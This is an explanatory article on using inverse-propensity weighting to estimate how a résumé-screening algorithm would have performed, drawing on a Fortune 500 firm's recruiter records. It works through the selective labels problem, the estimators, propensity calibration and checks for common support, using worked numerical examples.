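# Estimating how a hiring algorithm would have performed from records of human decisions: inverse-propensity weighting

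## Why past hiring records do not show how an algorithm would have done

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) is a statistical method for estimating a group's average outcome when only some members' outcomes are recorded. It weights each recorded outcome in inverse proportion to the probability that it was recorded, so someone whose type is rarely observed represents many similar people whose outcomes are missing. Economists have used it to estimate how a résumé-screening algorithm would have performed at a firm where human recruiters chose whom to interview.

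Many employers have reason to want to know how a hiring algorithm would have performed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants above 90%. A firm could test such a tool with a randomised experiment, sending some applications to people and others to software, but that takes months and puts an untried tool in charge of real applicants. Most firms already hold years of old applications and could run the algorithm on those instead, but they would have no outcomes for most of its picks because recruiters rejected those applicants.

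### The hiring funnel and its records

Hiring is a funnel in which each stage passes on a fraction of the people who reached it. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes the funnel at a Fortune 500 company that recruits for business and data analysis jobs. Each opening draws about 200 online applications. Recruiters, who are full-time human-resources staff, reject about 95% of applicants based on the applications alone, without meeting anyone. The rest have a first interview, often a case exercise, and the stronger ones return for interviews with their likely future colleagues. The hiring team then grades each candidate against a rubric and votes on whether to make an offer, which the candidate may decline.

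The company's files cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019, and they thin out quickly on the way down.

| Stage | Who decides | What the records hold | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant | Self-reported race and gender, education, work history, referral, job applied for | 100% |
| Résumé screen | A recruiter | Interview or rejection | 5.4% get an interview |
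| Offer | The hiring team | Interview performance; offer or none | 1.1% |
| Hire | The candidate | Acceptance or refusal | 0.6% |
| Work | Managers | Mid-year ratings and promotions, for some hires | Under 0.6% |

According to the 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration*, an identification number for each candidate links the files. So the analyst has a full description of every applicant, but interview results for fewer than 5,000 and usable performance ratings for only 180.

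A screening rule is any procedure, human or algorithmic, that decides which applicants get an interview. Its hiring yield is the share of interviewed applicants who are hired. The recruiters' yield at this company was about 10%. Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, so a rule with a higher yield would save the firm money.

### Notation

X stands for the covariates, the recorded facts about an applicant that the analyst can use. I is the human decision, which equals 1 if the recruiters interviewed the applicant and 0 if not. I^ML (ML for machine learning) is the algorithm's decision about the same applicant, coded the same way. Y equals 1 if the firm would hire the applicant after an interview and 0 if not.

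Y is what statisticians call a potential outcome, meaning that every applicant has a value of Y, including those whom nobody interviewed. The firm learns that value only when I equals 1. The algorithm's hiring yield is the average of Y among applicants with I^ML equal to 1.

Y is also narrower than "quality". It depends on both the firm's hiring standards and the applicant's willingness to accept an offer, and if interviewers judge some group unfairly, Y reflects that unfairness. Li and colleagues accept this and ask only whether an algorithm improves the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

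The notation also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, not on who or what made it or on decisions about anyone else, as D'Amour (2025) explains in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Hiring does not quite meet this condition. Interviewers who know that software picked a candidate may grade differently, and a firm with one vacancy cannot hire two excellent interviewees.

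### What rerunning the algorithm can answer

An analyst can run the algorithm on the covariates of every past applicant to find out whom it would have selected. D'Amour calls software "backtestable" in this sense. Recruiters are not, because they cannot decide an old case afresh.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications that models from one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Because the same inputs always give the same score, they could compute what would have happened if every applicant had applied to every position. They found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. They also compared recommendation rates by race, which were 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants overall, and found larger gaps at some positions. These calculations did not require any interview results.

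Missing demographic records leave the demographic answers incomplete. Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants. At the company in *Hiring as Exploration*, 7% of applicants had no race recorded or declined to give it. The rerun is exact only for an algorithm that stays fixed, and some algorithms retrain on the results of the people they choose. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that wants to interview 50 theatre majors when the recruiters interviewed only five. It can learn from five results instead of 50, so its later choices may differ from those it would have made in live use.

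### What the rerun cannot answer

It is harder to tell how the people the algorithm selects would have fared, because the outcome Y is recorded only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected (I = 1). This is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release defendants at random.

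Past records lack outcomes for the people who were turned down. D'Amour met this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had made, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. When the software would have made a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment to examine. The same is true of résumé screening. If the algorithm would reject someone whom the recruiters interviewed, the files show what the firm would have lost. If it would interview someone whom they rejected, the files don't show how that person would have done, and these are the people a firm might want an algorithm to find.

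Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people apply, recruiters interview 50 and the firm hires five of them, a yield of 10%. The algorithm also picks 50 people. The recruiters interviewed ten of these, and the firm hired two. The recruiters rejected the other 40 without interviewing them. If the firm would have hired none of the 40, the algorithm's yield is 2 out of 50, or 4%. If it would have hired all of them, the yield is 42 out of 50, or 84%. The records alone are consistent with any yield in that range, so they cannot show whether the algorithm beats the recruiters.

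### Three shortcuts that mislead

Analysts and vendors have several ways of getting a single number from such records, and three are common enough to need a response.

One approach is to score the algorithm only on applicants whom both it and the recruiters chose. In the example, 2 of those 10 succeeded, a yield of 20%, which is twice the recruiters' figure. But the algorithm on its own would have selected 50 people, including 40 whom the recruiters rejected. If the recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants, those 40 are worse than the ten they kept, and 20% is too high. If they turned away good people for bad reasons, it could be too low. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes (2026)* describes the same bias in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where some patients' outcomes are never observed.

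Restricting the comparison to interviewed applicants can also make the recruiters look worse than they are. Li and colleagues point out that recruiters may be most useful for screening out the weakest applicants. Among the people who remain, the recruiters' preferences might then be unrelated to who gets hired, even if they were highly informative about the whole pool.

Another shortcut sets Y to 0 for everyone the recruiters rejected, although a rejection does not show what Y would have been. The 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration* reports that commercial hiring algorithms commonly do this in their training data. When used to judge performance, this shortcut favors the recruiters. The example contains only five known hires, all found by the recruiters, so the best that any algorithm choosing 50 people can do is include all five and tie with the recruiters at 10%. Every good applicant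 the recruiters overlooked counts as a failure for an algorithm that chooses them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, recommends marking such outcomes as missing.

The remaining shortcut ignores Y and measures how closely the algorithm matches the recruiters. This is convenient because there is a human decision for every applicant. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that earlier accuracy studies of language models as résumé screeners relied on correlation with human ratings or overlap with past hires, which they consider a poor baseline because people also make invalid and biased choices. Software that copied the recruiters perfectly would agree with them completely but have the same 10% yield. The algorithm in the example agrees with them on ten of its 50 picks,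 which is consistent with a yield as low as 4% or as high as 84%. Recruiters also disagree with one another, so Zhao and Wei would not call agreement with a single recruiter human-level performance unless the evaluator also reports how much recruiters vary.

Castleman and colleagues avoid human judgements by building pairs of résumés in which one has strictly more of the relevant qualifications, then checking whether a model prefers it. This is a sensible minimum requirement for a screener. The test can't show what hiring yield a particular firm would get, because real applicants rarely differ this clearly and the test doesn't involve the firm's interviewers.

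### What weighting has to assume

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) uses the outcomes of interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants whom the recruiters rejected. It gives the most weight to interviewed applicants with a low human propensity, p(I=1|X), which is the probability that recruiters interview an applicant with covariates X. This works only if the recruiters' past decisions meet two conditions.

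The first assumption, selection on observables, is that among applicants with the same covariates, those interviewed and those not interviewed would have had the same outcomes on average. It would hold even if the recruiters had picked at random or been prejudiced about something the files record. It fails when they acted on information that is related to Y and missing from X, which is called selection on unobservables.

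Suppose the 50 theatre majors all look alike in the database. The recruiter reads their cover letters, which the database does not keep, and interviews the five who describe teaching themselves statistics. Those five do well. An analyst who sees only the database will assume the other 45 would have done as well, and will overrate any algorithm that selects them. At the company in *Hiring as Exploration*, recruiters generally saw no cover letters, which makes it easier to believe that applicants with the same records had the same prospects whether or not they were interviewed. But the recruiters did see which university an applicant attended, while the researchers' covariates included only details such as its rank and region.

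Prejudice can cause the same problem. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, consider a manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. The African Americans who meet it are, as a group, stronger on traits missing from the data, so a model trained on them will be too optimistic about the other African American applicants.

The second assumption is common support: every kind of applicant the algorithm would select had some chance of being interviewed by the recruiters. Automatic filters commonly break this assumption. Half of US companies filter out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history, according to a 2021 Harvard Gazette interview about *Hidden Workers*, a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues. An accountant who spent a year caring for a parent might rank near the top under an algorithm that looks at skills. But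 if the firm's filter rejected everyone with such a gap, its records contain no interview outcomes for these applicants that could be given extra weight.

The accountant's case involves no unrecorded information, since the gap is on the résumé. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even when decision-makers used only recorded information. Statisticians who want an exact estimate therefore require both conditions, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* does under the names "conditional missing at random" and "strict overlap".

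In practice, making one of the two assumptions more plausible can make the other less plausible. An analyst worried about hidden information will want to add covariates, such as the exact university instead of its rank. But each added detail divides the applicants into smaller groups, and the recruiters may never have interviewed anyone from some of those universities.

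## Theory: how reweighting estimates the missing outcomes

Reweighting is easiest to follow when applicants come in a few types, with identical covariates within each type. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm. The recruiters interview 100 of them and the firm hires 12, so the recruiters' yield is 12%.

| Type | Applicants | Interviewed | Hired | Human propensity | Yield among interviewed | Algorithm's choice |
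|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | Interview |
| B | 80 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 12.5% | Interview |
| C | 410 | 82 | 6 | 20% | 7.3% | Reject |
| D | 490 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Unknown | Reject |

The algorithm also picks 100 people, everyone in types A and B. The recruiters interviewed 18 of them and the firm hired six, a yield of 33%. But the 18 are not representative of the 100, because the recruiters interviewed half of type A and only a tenth of type B. As a result, type A makes up ten of the 18 but only a fifth of the algorithm's picks.

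IPW corrects the proportions by giving each interviewed applicant of type A a weight of 2, because the recruiters interviewed one in two, and each interviewed applicant of type B a weight of 10, because they interviewed one in ten. The five hires in type A then count as ten, as does the single hire in type B. That makes 20 hires among 100 picks, so the estimated yield is 20%. The algorithm still does better than the recruiters, but by much less than under the unweighted estimate of 33%.

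The estimate depends heavily on that one hire in type B. If the firm had turned that person down, the estimate would be 10%, which is worse than the recruiters. If it had hired one more, the estimate would be 30%. Common support holds only because the algorithm rejects type D, which the recruiters never interviewed.

### The derivation

The quantity to estimate is the algorithm's hiring yield, E[Y|I^ML=1]. The derivation below follows the appendix of *Hiring as Exploration*, and it starts by splitting this average by covariates:

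E[Y|I^ML=1] = Σ p(X|I^ML=1) × E[Y|I^ML=1, X]

The sum runs over all values of X. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 times the yield of type A plus 0.8 times the yield of type B. Bayes' rule turns the first factor into something that depends on how the algorithm chooses:

p(X|I^ML=1) = p(I^ML=1|X) × p(X) / p(I^ML=1)

The records of outcomes cover interviewed applicants, not all applicants, so the next step applies Bayes' rule to the recruiters and solves for p(X):

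p(X) = p(X|I=1) × p(I=1) / p(I=1|X)

Here the human propensity enters the denominator, which is why it can't be zero for anyone the algorithm picks. Putting both expressions into the first line gives:

E[Y|I^ML=1] = p(I=1)/p(I^ML=1) × Σ p(X|I=1) × p(I^ML=1|X)/p(I=1|X) × E[Y|I^ML=1, X]

So far, the derivation has used only the rules of probability and that condition on the denominator. The last factor is still a problem, because it is the average outcome of people whom the recruiters mostly rejected.

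**Selection on observables enters here:** E[Y|I^ML=1, X] = E[Y|I=1, X]

This line replaces the unknown average with one that the firm has on file. Half of this step holds automatically. A fixed algorithm uses only X, so once X is known, the algorithm's choice of a person carries no further information about them. The same may not be true of recruiters' choices. In type B they interviewed eight people and rejected 72, and using the line means assuming that the 72 would also have had a yield of 12.5%, which more data on the eight can't confirm.

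After the replacement, the sum weights each value of X by its share of the interviewed group, p(X|I=1). It is therefore an average over interviewed applicants:

E[Y|I^ML=1] = [p(I=1)/p(I^ML=1)] × E[(p(I^ML=1|X)/p(I=1|X)) Y | I=1]

For a fixed rule, the numerator p(I^ML=1|X) is either 0 or 1, since the rule always makes the same decision about applicants with the same covariates. An interviewed applicant whom the algorithm would reject gets a weight of 0, and one whom it would pick gets a weight of 1/p(I=1|X). The 82 interviewed applicants of type C get a weight of 0, so they drop out of the estimate. The numerator would fall between 0 and 1 only if the algorithm involved chance, for example by drawing lots among tied applicants.

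The leading ratio equals 1 when both screens pick the same number of people. Li and colleagues ensured this by having their algorithms select as many applicants each month as the recruiters had interviewed. If the numbers differ, the estimate must include the ratio. Suppose the algorithm picked only type A, which is 2% of applicants, while the recruiters interviewed 10%. The ratio is then 10% / 2% = 5. The weighted outcomes average 10% over all 100 interviewed applicants, and multiplying by 5 gives 50%, which is type A's yield.

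### Where the method comes from

The weights come from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson published the general technique in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to select some units than others. If the survey selects person k with probability π_k and records a value y_k, the sum of y_k/π_k over the sample estimates the population total. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls the factor 1/π_k the design weight. When everyone has the same chance of selection, dividing the estimated total by the population size gives the ordinary sample average.

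A survey statistician chooses those probabilities in advance, but an analyst of hiring records has to infer the probability that a recruiter will interview someone from what recruiters did. The theory for that case came about thirty years later and concerns medical and social studies in which the researchers did not assign the treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving a treatment given the recorded covariates. In hiring, the treatment is an interview.

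Their main result is that an analyst can adjust for this single number instead of the whole list of covariates. Suppose type B consisted of 40 career changers and 40 self-taught programmers, and the recruiters interviewed four of each. The two groups might have quite different yields, but an analyst who lumps them together still gets the right average for the 80, because the recruiters interviewed both groups at the same rate.

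Rosenbaum and Rubin proved this under a condition they called strong ignorability. It requires that, given the covariates, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and everyone has some chance of each treatment. These requirements are slightly stronger versions of selection on observables and common support than hiring needs. The formula above requires only that interviewed and non-interviewed applicants of the same type have the same average outcome, and it still works if the recruiters interviewed every applicant of some type.

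Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, supplied the version of reweighting that Li and colleagues cite. They began with a simplified problem in which, as in the résumé screen, the covariates are known for everyone but the outcome only for those selected. They then proved that, counterintuitively, weights based on estimated propensities give a more precise estimate than weights based on the true ones.

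For example, suppose the recruiters' true chance of interviewing someone of type A is 50%, but this year they happened to interview 12 of the 20, and the firm hired six. With the true weight of 2, the six hires count as 12, so the estimated yield for type A is 60%, even though the firm hired only half of those it interviewed. The observed interview rate of 12 in 20 gives a weight of 1.67, which corrects for the two extra interviews that happened by chance. The six hires then count as ten, and the estimated yield is 50%.

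Hirano and colleagues write in an earlier working paper that when covariates take only a few distinct values, adjusting for the estimated propensity is identical to adjusting for the covariates. The four types meet this condition, so weighting the 18 interviewees gives 20%, the same as multiplying each type's yield by its share of the algorithm's picks (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5%).

### Self-normalised weighting

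With real records the propensities come from a model and contain errors. Write p̂(X) for the estimated propensity and N for the number of people the algorithm picks. The plain estimate, for two screens of any size, is:

plain estimate = (1/N) × Σ Y/p̂(X)

The sum runs over the applicants whom both the recruiters and the algorithm chose. Self-normalised weighting runs over the same people but divides by the sum of their weights instead of by N:

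self-normalised estimate = Σ (Y/p̂(X)) / Σ (1/p̂(X))

In the example, the weights add up to 10 × 2 + 8 × 10 = 100, which equals N, so both versions give 20%. They differ when the propensities are wrong. If every estimated propensity is half its true value, all the weights double. The plain estimate then doubles to 40%, while the self-normalised one stays at 20% because its numerator and denominator both double.

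Errors that affect some types more than others do not cancel. If the model estimates type B's propensity at 5% instead of 10%, the plain estimate is 30% and the self-normalised one is 16.7%. If it estimates that propensity at 1%, the plain estimate is 110%, an impossible yield. The self-normalised estimate is 13.4%, which is still wrong, but self-normalised estimates can never fall outside the range of the recorded outcomes. A sum of weights far from N is a warning, because it means that the interviewed applicants represent too many people or too few.

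Researchers who evaluate recommendation software use the same two estimators. The plain one is unbiased when the propensities are known, but its estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, describes self-normalising as a way to reduce this variation by accepting a small bias that vanishes as the sample grows.

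The choice matters more when an analyst uses the same records to build and score the algorithm. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) showed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that software trained to do well on the plain estimate can suffer from "propensity overfitting." A flexible hiring algorithm could raise its score by selecting the kinds of candidates whom recruiters rarely interview but happened to interview in these records, because those candidates have large weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes most of the benefit of doing so.

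### Outcome regression and the doubly robust estimator

An analyst can also skip the propensities and model the outcome. Outcome regression fits a model m̂(X) of the chance that the firm hires an interviewed applicant with covariates X, then averages its predictions over everyone the algorithm picks:

regression estimate = (1/N) × Σ m̂(X)

This sum runs over all N picks, including those the recruiters rejected. With the correct yields for types A and B, it gives 20% again. If the model is too crude to tell the types apart and assigns both the pooled yield of 6 in 18, it gives 33%, the misleading figure from before. Regression also produces a number where IPW can't, such as a yield for type D, but that prediction depends entirely on how the model extends the pattern from types A to C.

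The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the regression prediction for each pick, then uses the interviewed picks to measure how far off the predictions are, weighting those errors by the inverse propensity:

doubly robust estimate = (1/N) × Σ (m̂(X) + I × (Y − m̂(X))/p̂(X))

The sum again covers all N picks, and the second term is zero for those the recruiters did not interview. For example, suppose we use the crude regression that predicts 33% for everyone. The firm hired 5 people from type A, 1.67 more than the 3.33 predicted, and 1 person from type B, 1.67 fewer than the 2.67 predicted. Weighted by 2 and 10, these errors are +3.3 and −16.7, a total of −13.3 hires among 100 picks. Subtracting 13.3 points from 33.3% gives 20%.

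The name means that either model can be wrong as long as the other is right. The table shows the example with each of two mistakes alone and with both.

| Mistake | Plain | Self-normalised | Regression | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Type B's propensity set at 5%, not 10% | 30% | 16.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Regression predicts 33% for both types | 20% | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
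| Both | 30% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% |

The last row shows that the doubly robust estimate is not always the safe choice. When both models are wrong, it can do worse than any of the others, because inflated weights multiply the regression's errors. It does well when both models are roughly right, because its bias depends on the product of their errors, which is very small when both errors are small.

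Double robustness does not protect against selection on unobservables. If the eight interviewed type B applicants do not represent the other 72, all four columns of the table are wrong.

Jeunen's alternative to self-normalising is a stripped-down relative of the doubly robust estimator. It replaces the regression with one constant, a baseline β that is the same for everybody:

baseline estimate = β + (1/N) × Σ I × (Y − β)/p̂(X)

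Jeunen proved that, in large samples, the best choice of β gives an error no larger than self-normalising does, and usually a smaller one. Self-normalising is nearly equivalent to setting β to the true yield, which is seldom the best value. Jeunen still regards self-normalising as a stable and convenient default for very small samples.

For a résumé screen, self-normalising or using a baseline may make the estimate only slightly more precise. Jeunen's variance formulas, applied to the four types with known propensities and the 100 picks treated as a random draw, give a standard error of 10.8 percentage points for the plain estimate, 10.3 for the self-normalised one and 10.1 for the best baseline. All three are larger than the eight-point gap between the algorithm and the recruiters. The errors remain large because only eight people were interviewed from a type that accounts for 80 of the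 picks, and changing the formula does not add data on that type.

### Estimating the propensity

With four types of applicant, we can estimate the propensity by counting the share of each type that was interviewed. With real résumés, almost every applicant has a unique combination of characteristics. Li and colleagues describe each applicant with 106 variables, so the observed interview rate for most exact combinations would be either 0% or 100%. Rosenbaum and Rubin anticipated this problem and recommended estimating the propensity with a model, such as a logistic regression, that also uses information from similar applicants.

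The model at the Fortune 500 company is a logistic lasso, a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the recruiters' decisions on the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, then used it to assign propensities to the 39,947 who applied from January 2018 onwards. This assumes that the recruiters did not change how they chose. The overall interview rate, at least, was similar in the two periods, at 5.4% and 5.7%.

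Li and colleagues report that the model ranks a randomly chosen interviewed applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one about 77% of the time. That is a respectable score, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate, and IPW depends on their accuracy. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so squaring every probability or doubling the odds would leave it unchanged. The weights would change, because they are calculated from the probabilities themselves.

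IPW needs a calibrated propensity model, meaning that recruiters interviewed about 5% of the applicants to whom it assigns a propensity of 5%. Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, hiring scientists at Amazon, faced a similar gap in their data because job performance is known only for people the company hired. In *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, they advise training the propensity model on a representative sample and judging it by a strictly proper scoring rule, which a model optimises only by predicting the true probabilities. They then compute the weights for people outside the training sample, because an overfitted model gives the people interviewed in its training data propensities near 100%, which leaves their weights close to 1.

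Classification accuracy, a more common target, is not a proper scoring rule. It depends only on whether a prediction falls on the correct side of a cut-off, so with a cut-off of 50%, predictions of 51% and 99% count the same.

### Models trained on balanced data

Balancing the training data is the most likely cause of badly calibrated propensities. A model could match about 95% of these recruiters' decisions by predicting rejection for everyone. Data scientists often prevent this by undersampling, which means keeping all the interviewed applicants but only a random fraction b of the rest, usually chosen so that the two groups are the same size. Half of the applicants in the balanced data were interviewed, so the model's output s is far higher than the actual probability of an interview.

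The size of the distortion follows from the odds. Undersampling leaves the number of interviewed applicants alone and multiplies the number of rejected ones by b, so the odds of an interview in the training data are 1/b times the true odds. Undoing this means multiplying the model's odds, s/(1 − s), by b. Converted back into a probability, that gives:

true propensity = b·s / (b·s + 1 − s)

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits this form of the correction to *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) and traces related solutions back to 2001.

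At the Fortune 500 company, recruiters interviewed 2,617 applicants in the training period and rejected 46,102. A balanced sample would keep 2,617 of the 46,102 rejected applicants, so b is about 0.057. If the model's output for an applicant is 0.5, the true propensity is 0.0285/0.5285, or 5.4%. An analyst who used the output uncorrected would give this applicant a weight of 2 instead of the correct 18.5.

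| Model's output | True propensity | Weight from the raw output | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.9% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5.4% | 2 | 18.5 |
| 20% | 1.4% | 5 | 71 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 20 | 334 |

The raw weights are too small, by a factor that ranges from less than 3 at the top of the table to almost 17 at the bottom. Self-normalising can't correct this, because it cancels an error only when the factor is the same for everyone.

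In the four-type example, balancing would mean keeping 100 of the 900 rejected applicants. The model's outputs would then be 90% for type A, 69% for C, 50% for B and 0% for D, which is the right order. Without correction, the plain estimate would be 7.6%, below the recruiters' 12%, and the self-normalised estimate would be 27.9%. So the same mistake can make a good algorithm look worse than the recruiters or better than it is, depending on the formula. The weights add up to 27 instead of 100, which should make the analyst suspicious.

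It is not clear whether this affects the company's propensities. In the appendix to the 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues write that they trained all their models on balanced samples, but also that the training sample for the interview model consisted of all applicants from 2016 and 2017. If they left this model's data unbalanced, its output can serve as a propensity directly. If they balanced it, the output needs the correction, and their description of the model doesn't mention one.

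Studies outside hiring suggest that balancing training data has little benefit and can distort predicted risks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of balancing methods, cites work on 1,566 prediction models built from four health databases. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not improve how well the models ranked patients, and they led to overestimated risks. The review also cites simulations in which recalibrating the models afterwards did not always undo the harm.

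The correction formula assumes a model that fits the balanced data perfectly, and Phelps and colleagues point out that it leaves any other error in place. They compared it with methods that learn the correction from the full data, such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the model's output to the observed rate. Platt's scaling, a popular alternative, fits a logistic regression to the output. They proved that it can't correctly calibrate a model that is perfect on its undersampled data unless the analyst first converts the output to log odds. For general use, they recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the log odds. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, studied models built from many decision trees and also advises recalibrating on data whenever the probabilities are used to make decisions.

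A firm that wants to run IPW can avoid most of this by training the propensity model on all its applicants. Recruiters' decisions, unlike interview outcomes, are recorded for every applicant, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise at this stage. The firm can therefore check calibration directly by grouping applicants by predicted propensity and counting how many in each group the recruiters interviewed.

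A model needs to pass that check, but it can pass and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose it assigns a propensity of 18% to everyone in types A and B. It is perfectly calibrated, since the recruiters interviewed 18 of those 100 people, but it gives all 18 the same weight and returns the misleading 33%. A second check is to compare the weighted interviewees with the algorithm's picks on every recorded covariate, which should be similar in both groups. This catches the error, because type A makes up 56% of the weighted group and only 20% of the picks.

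## Theory: common support and how to check it

An analyst can make the weighted interviewees resemble the algorithm's picks only if recruiters interviewed somebody of every kind the algorithm picks. Written out, the common support condition is:

p(I=1|X) > 0 for every X with p(I^ML=1|X) > 0

The human propensity can be zero anywhere else, as it is for type D in the four-type example. Support therefore depends on both screening rules, so a firm comparing two algorithms has to check each of them against the recruiters. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines support the same way for recommendation software, requiring the old system to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) requires the propensity to be above a small positive floor instead of just above zero, so a one-in-a-million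 chance of an interview does not count as support.

### Never interviewed or rarely interviewed

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes structural from practical failures of support. A failure is structural when some kind of applicant has no chance of an interview, for example because software rejects everyone with a gap in their work history. It is practical when the chance is above zero but so small that the records contain few or no such interviews. Collecting more records helps only with practical failures.

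A practical failure of common support can make an estimate very inaccurate even though the formula is valid. Suppose recruiters interview type D with a probability of 0.5%, and an algorithm picks the 20 people of type A and 80 people of type D. There is a 67% chance that the recruiters interviewed none of those 80. If they interviewed one, that person has a weight of 200, and the plain estimate is 210% if the firm hired that person and 10% if it did not. The plain estimate is right on average over many such samples, but a firm has only one sample.

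The records do not always show which kind of failure has occurred. Recruiters interviewed none of the 490 applicants of type D, which suggests a rule against them. But if the propensity were 0.5%, there would still be a 9% chance that none of the 490 got an interview. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table in which all 15 members of one group took the same action, and they conclude that only background knowledge can distinguish the two kinds of failure. A firm can get that knowledge by asking the recruiters and checking which filters the application software applies.

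Structural failures raise a further difficulty, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls philosophical. It is hard to say how someone would have done in an interview they could never have had. For example, an unlicensed applicant for a surgeon's job has no interview result, and it is not clear what one would mean.

### What the formulas return without support

Now suppose the propensity of type D is exactly zero. The algorithm again picks all 20 people of type A and 80 of the 490 people of type D at random. The recruiters interviewed ten of these 100 picks, all of type A, and the firm hired five of them. Each of the ten has a weight of 2, so the plain estimate is 5 × 2 / 100, or 10%. The self-normalised estimate is 10 / 20, or 50%.

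The records support neither number. We can infer from them that the firm would have hired about ten of the 20 people in type A, but they contain nothing about the other 80. The algorithm's yield could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if the firm would have hired none of the 80, to about 90%, if it would have hired all of them.

Plain weighting amounts to assuming that all 80 would have failed, and self-normalised weighting to assuming that they are just like type A. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the plain estimate is too low by exactly the contribution of the missing outcomes. More data from the same recruiters cannot reduce this error. The estimate is too low only because the analyst codes a hire as 1 and a failure as 0. An analyst who weighted the five failed interviews instead would get a failure rate of 10%, and so a yield of 90%. In their experiments, Sachdeva and colleagues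 shifted the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale. This leaves the problem the same, but software trained on the plain estimate did much worse.

The doubly robust estimator has the same weakness, because it relies on the regression's prediction wherever there are no interviews. The estimate is 15.9% if the regression predicts the same yield for type D as for type C, and 50% if it predicts the same yield as for type A.

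### Few people with large weights

Full support does not guarantee a usable estimate. The original algorithm, which picks types A and B, has support for all 100 of its picks, but the estimate of 20% comes from 18 interviewees. Eight of them, from type B, carry 80% of the weight. One more hire among those eight would raise the estimate to 30%, and one fewer would lower it to 10%. Such changes are likely. If the true yield of type B is 12.5%, eight interviews would produce no hires about a third of the time.

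The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as the weighted sample. Where w is each person's weight, the usual formula is:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 10 × 4 + 8 × 100 = 840. The effective sample size is 100² / 840, or about 12. If all 18 weights were equal, it would be 18.

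### The checks and what they can miss

An analyst can check for missing or thin support in several ways, and needs more than one to be reasonably safe. The table below applies these checks to three cases. In the first, the algorithm picks types A and B, and the propensities are correct. In the second, it picks types A and D, and a model estimates a propensity of 5% for type D, although recruiters never interview that type.

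Suppose a firm is hiring business analysts and data analysts, and the algorithm picks 25 economists and 25 programmers for each job. Recruiters interviewed ten of the economists who applied for business analysis and ten of the programmers who applied for data analysis. They interviewed no economists who applied for data analysis and no programmers who applied for business analysis. The firm hired eight of the 20 people interviewed. To estimate each applicant's probability of being interviewed, the evaluator fits a logistic regression to all 100 picks, with one term for background and one for the job. Since recruiters interviewed 20% of economists, 20% of programmers and 20% of the applicants for each job, the model gives everyone a propensity of 20%.

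| Check | Types A and B | Types A and D | Economists and programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fitted propensity among the picks | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Sum of weights (should be near 100) | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Largest weight | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Effective sample size | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Weighted interviewees match the picks on each covariate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-normalised estimate | 20% | 50% | 40% |
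| Yields the records allow, ignoring sampling error | 20% | 10% to 90% | 20% to 70% |

The most common check is a histogram of the fitted propensities of everyone the algorithm picked, including people whom the recruiters rejected. A cluster near zero is a sign that common support may fail. The absence of a cluster is weaker evidence that it holds, because many models cannot output a zero. A logistic regression, for example, always gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. *Hiring as Exploration* reports that every pick by its algorithms has a propensity in that range, but this is automatic with such a model. The informative finding is that none of the propensities clustered near zero.

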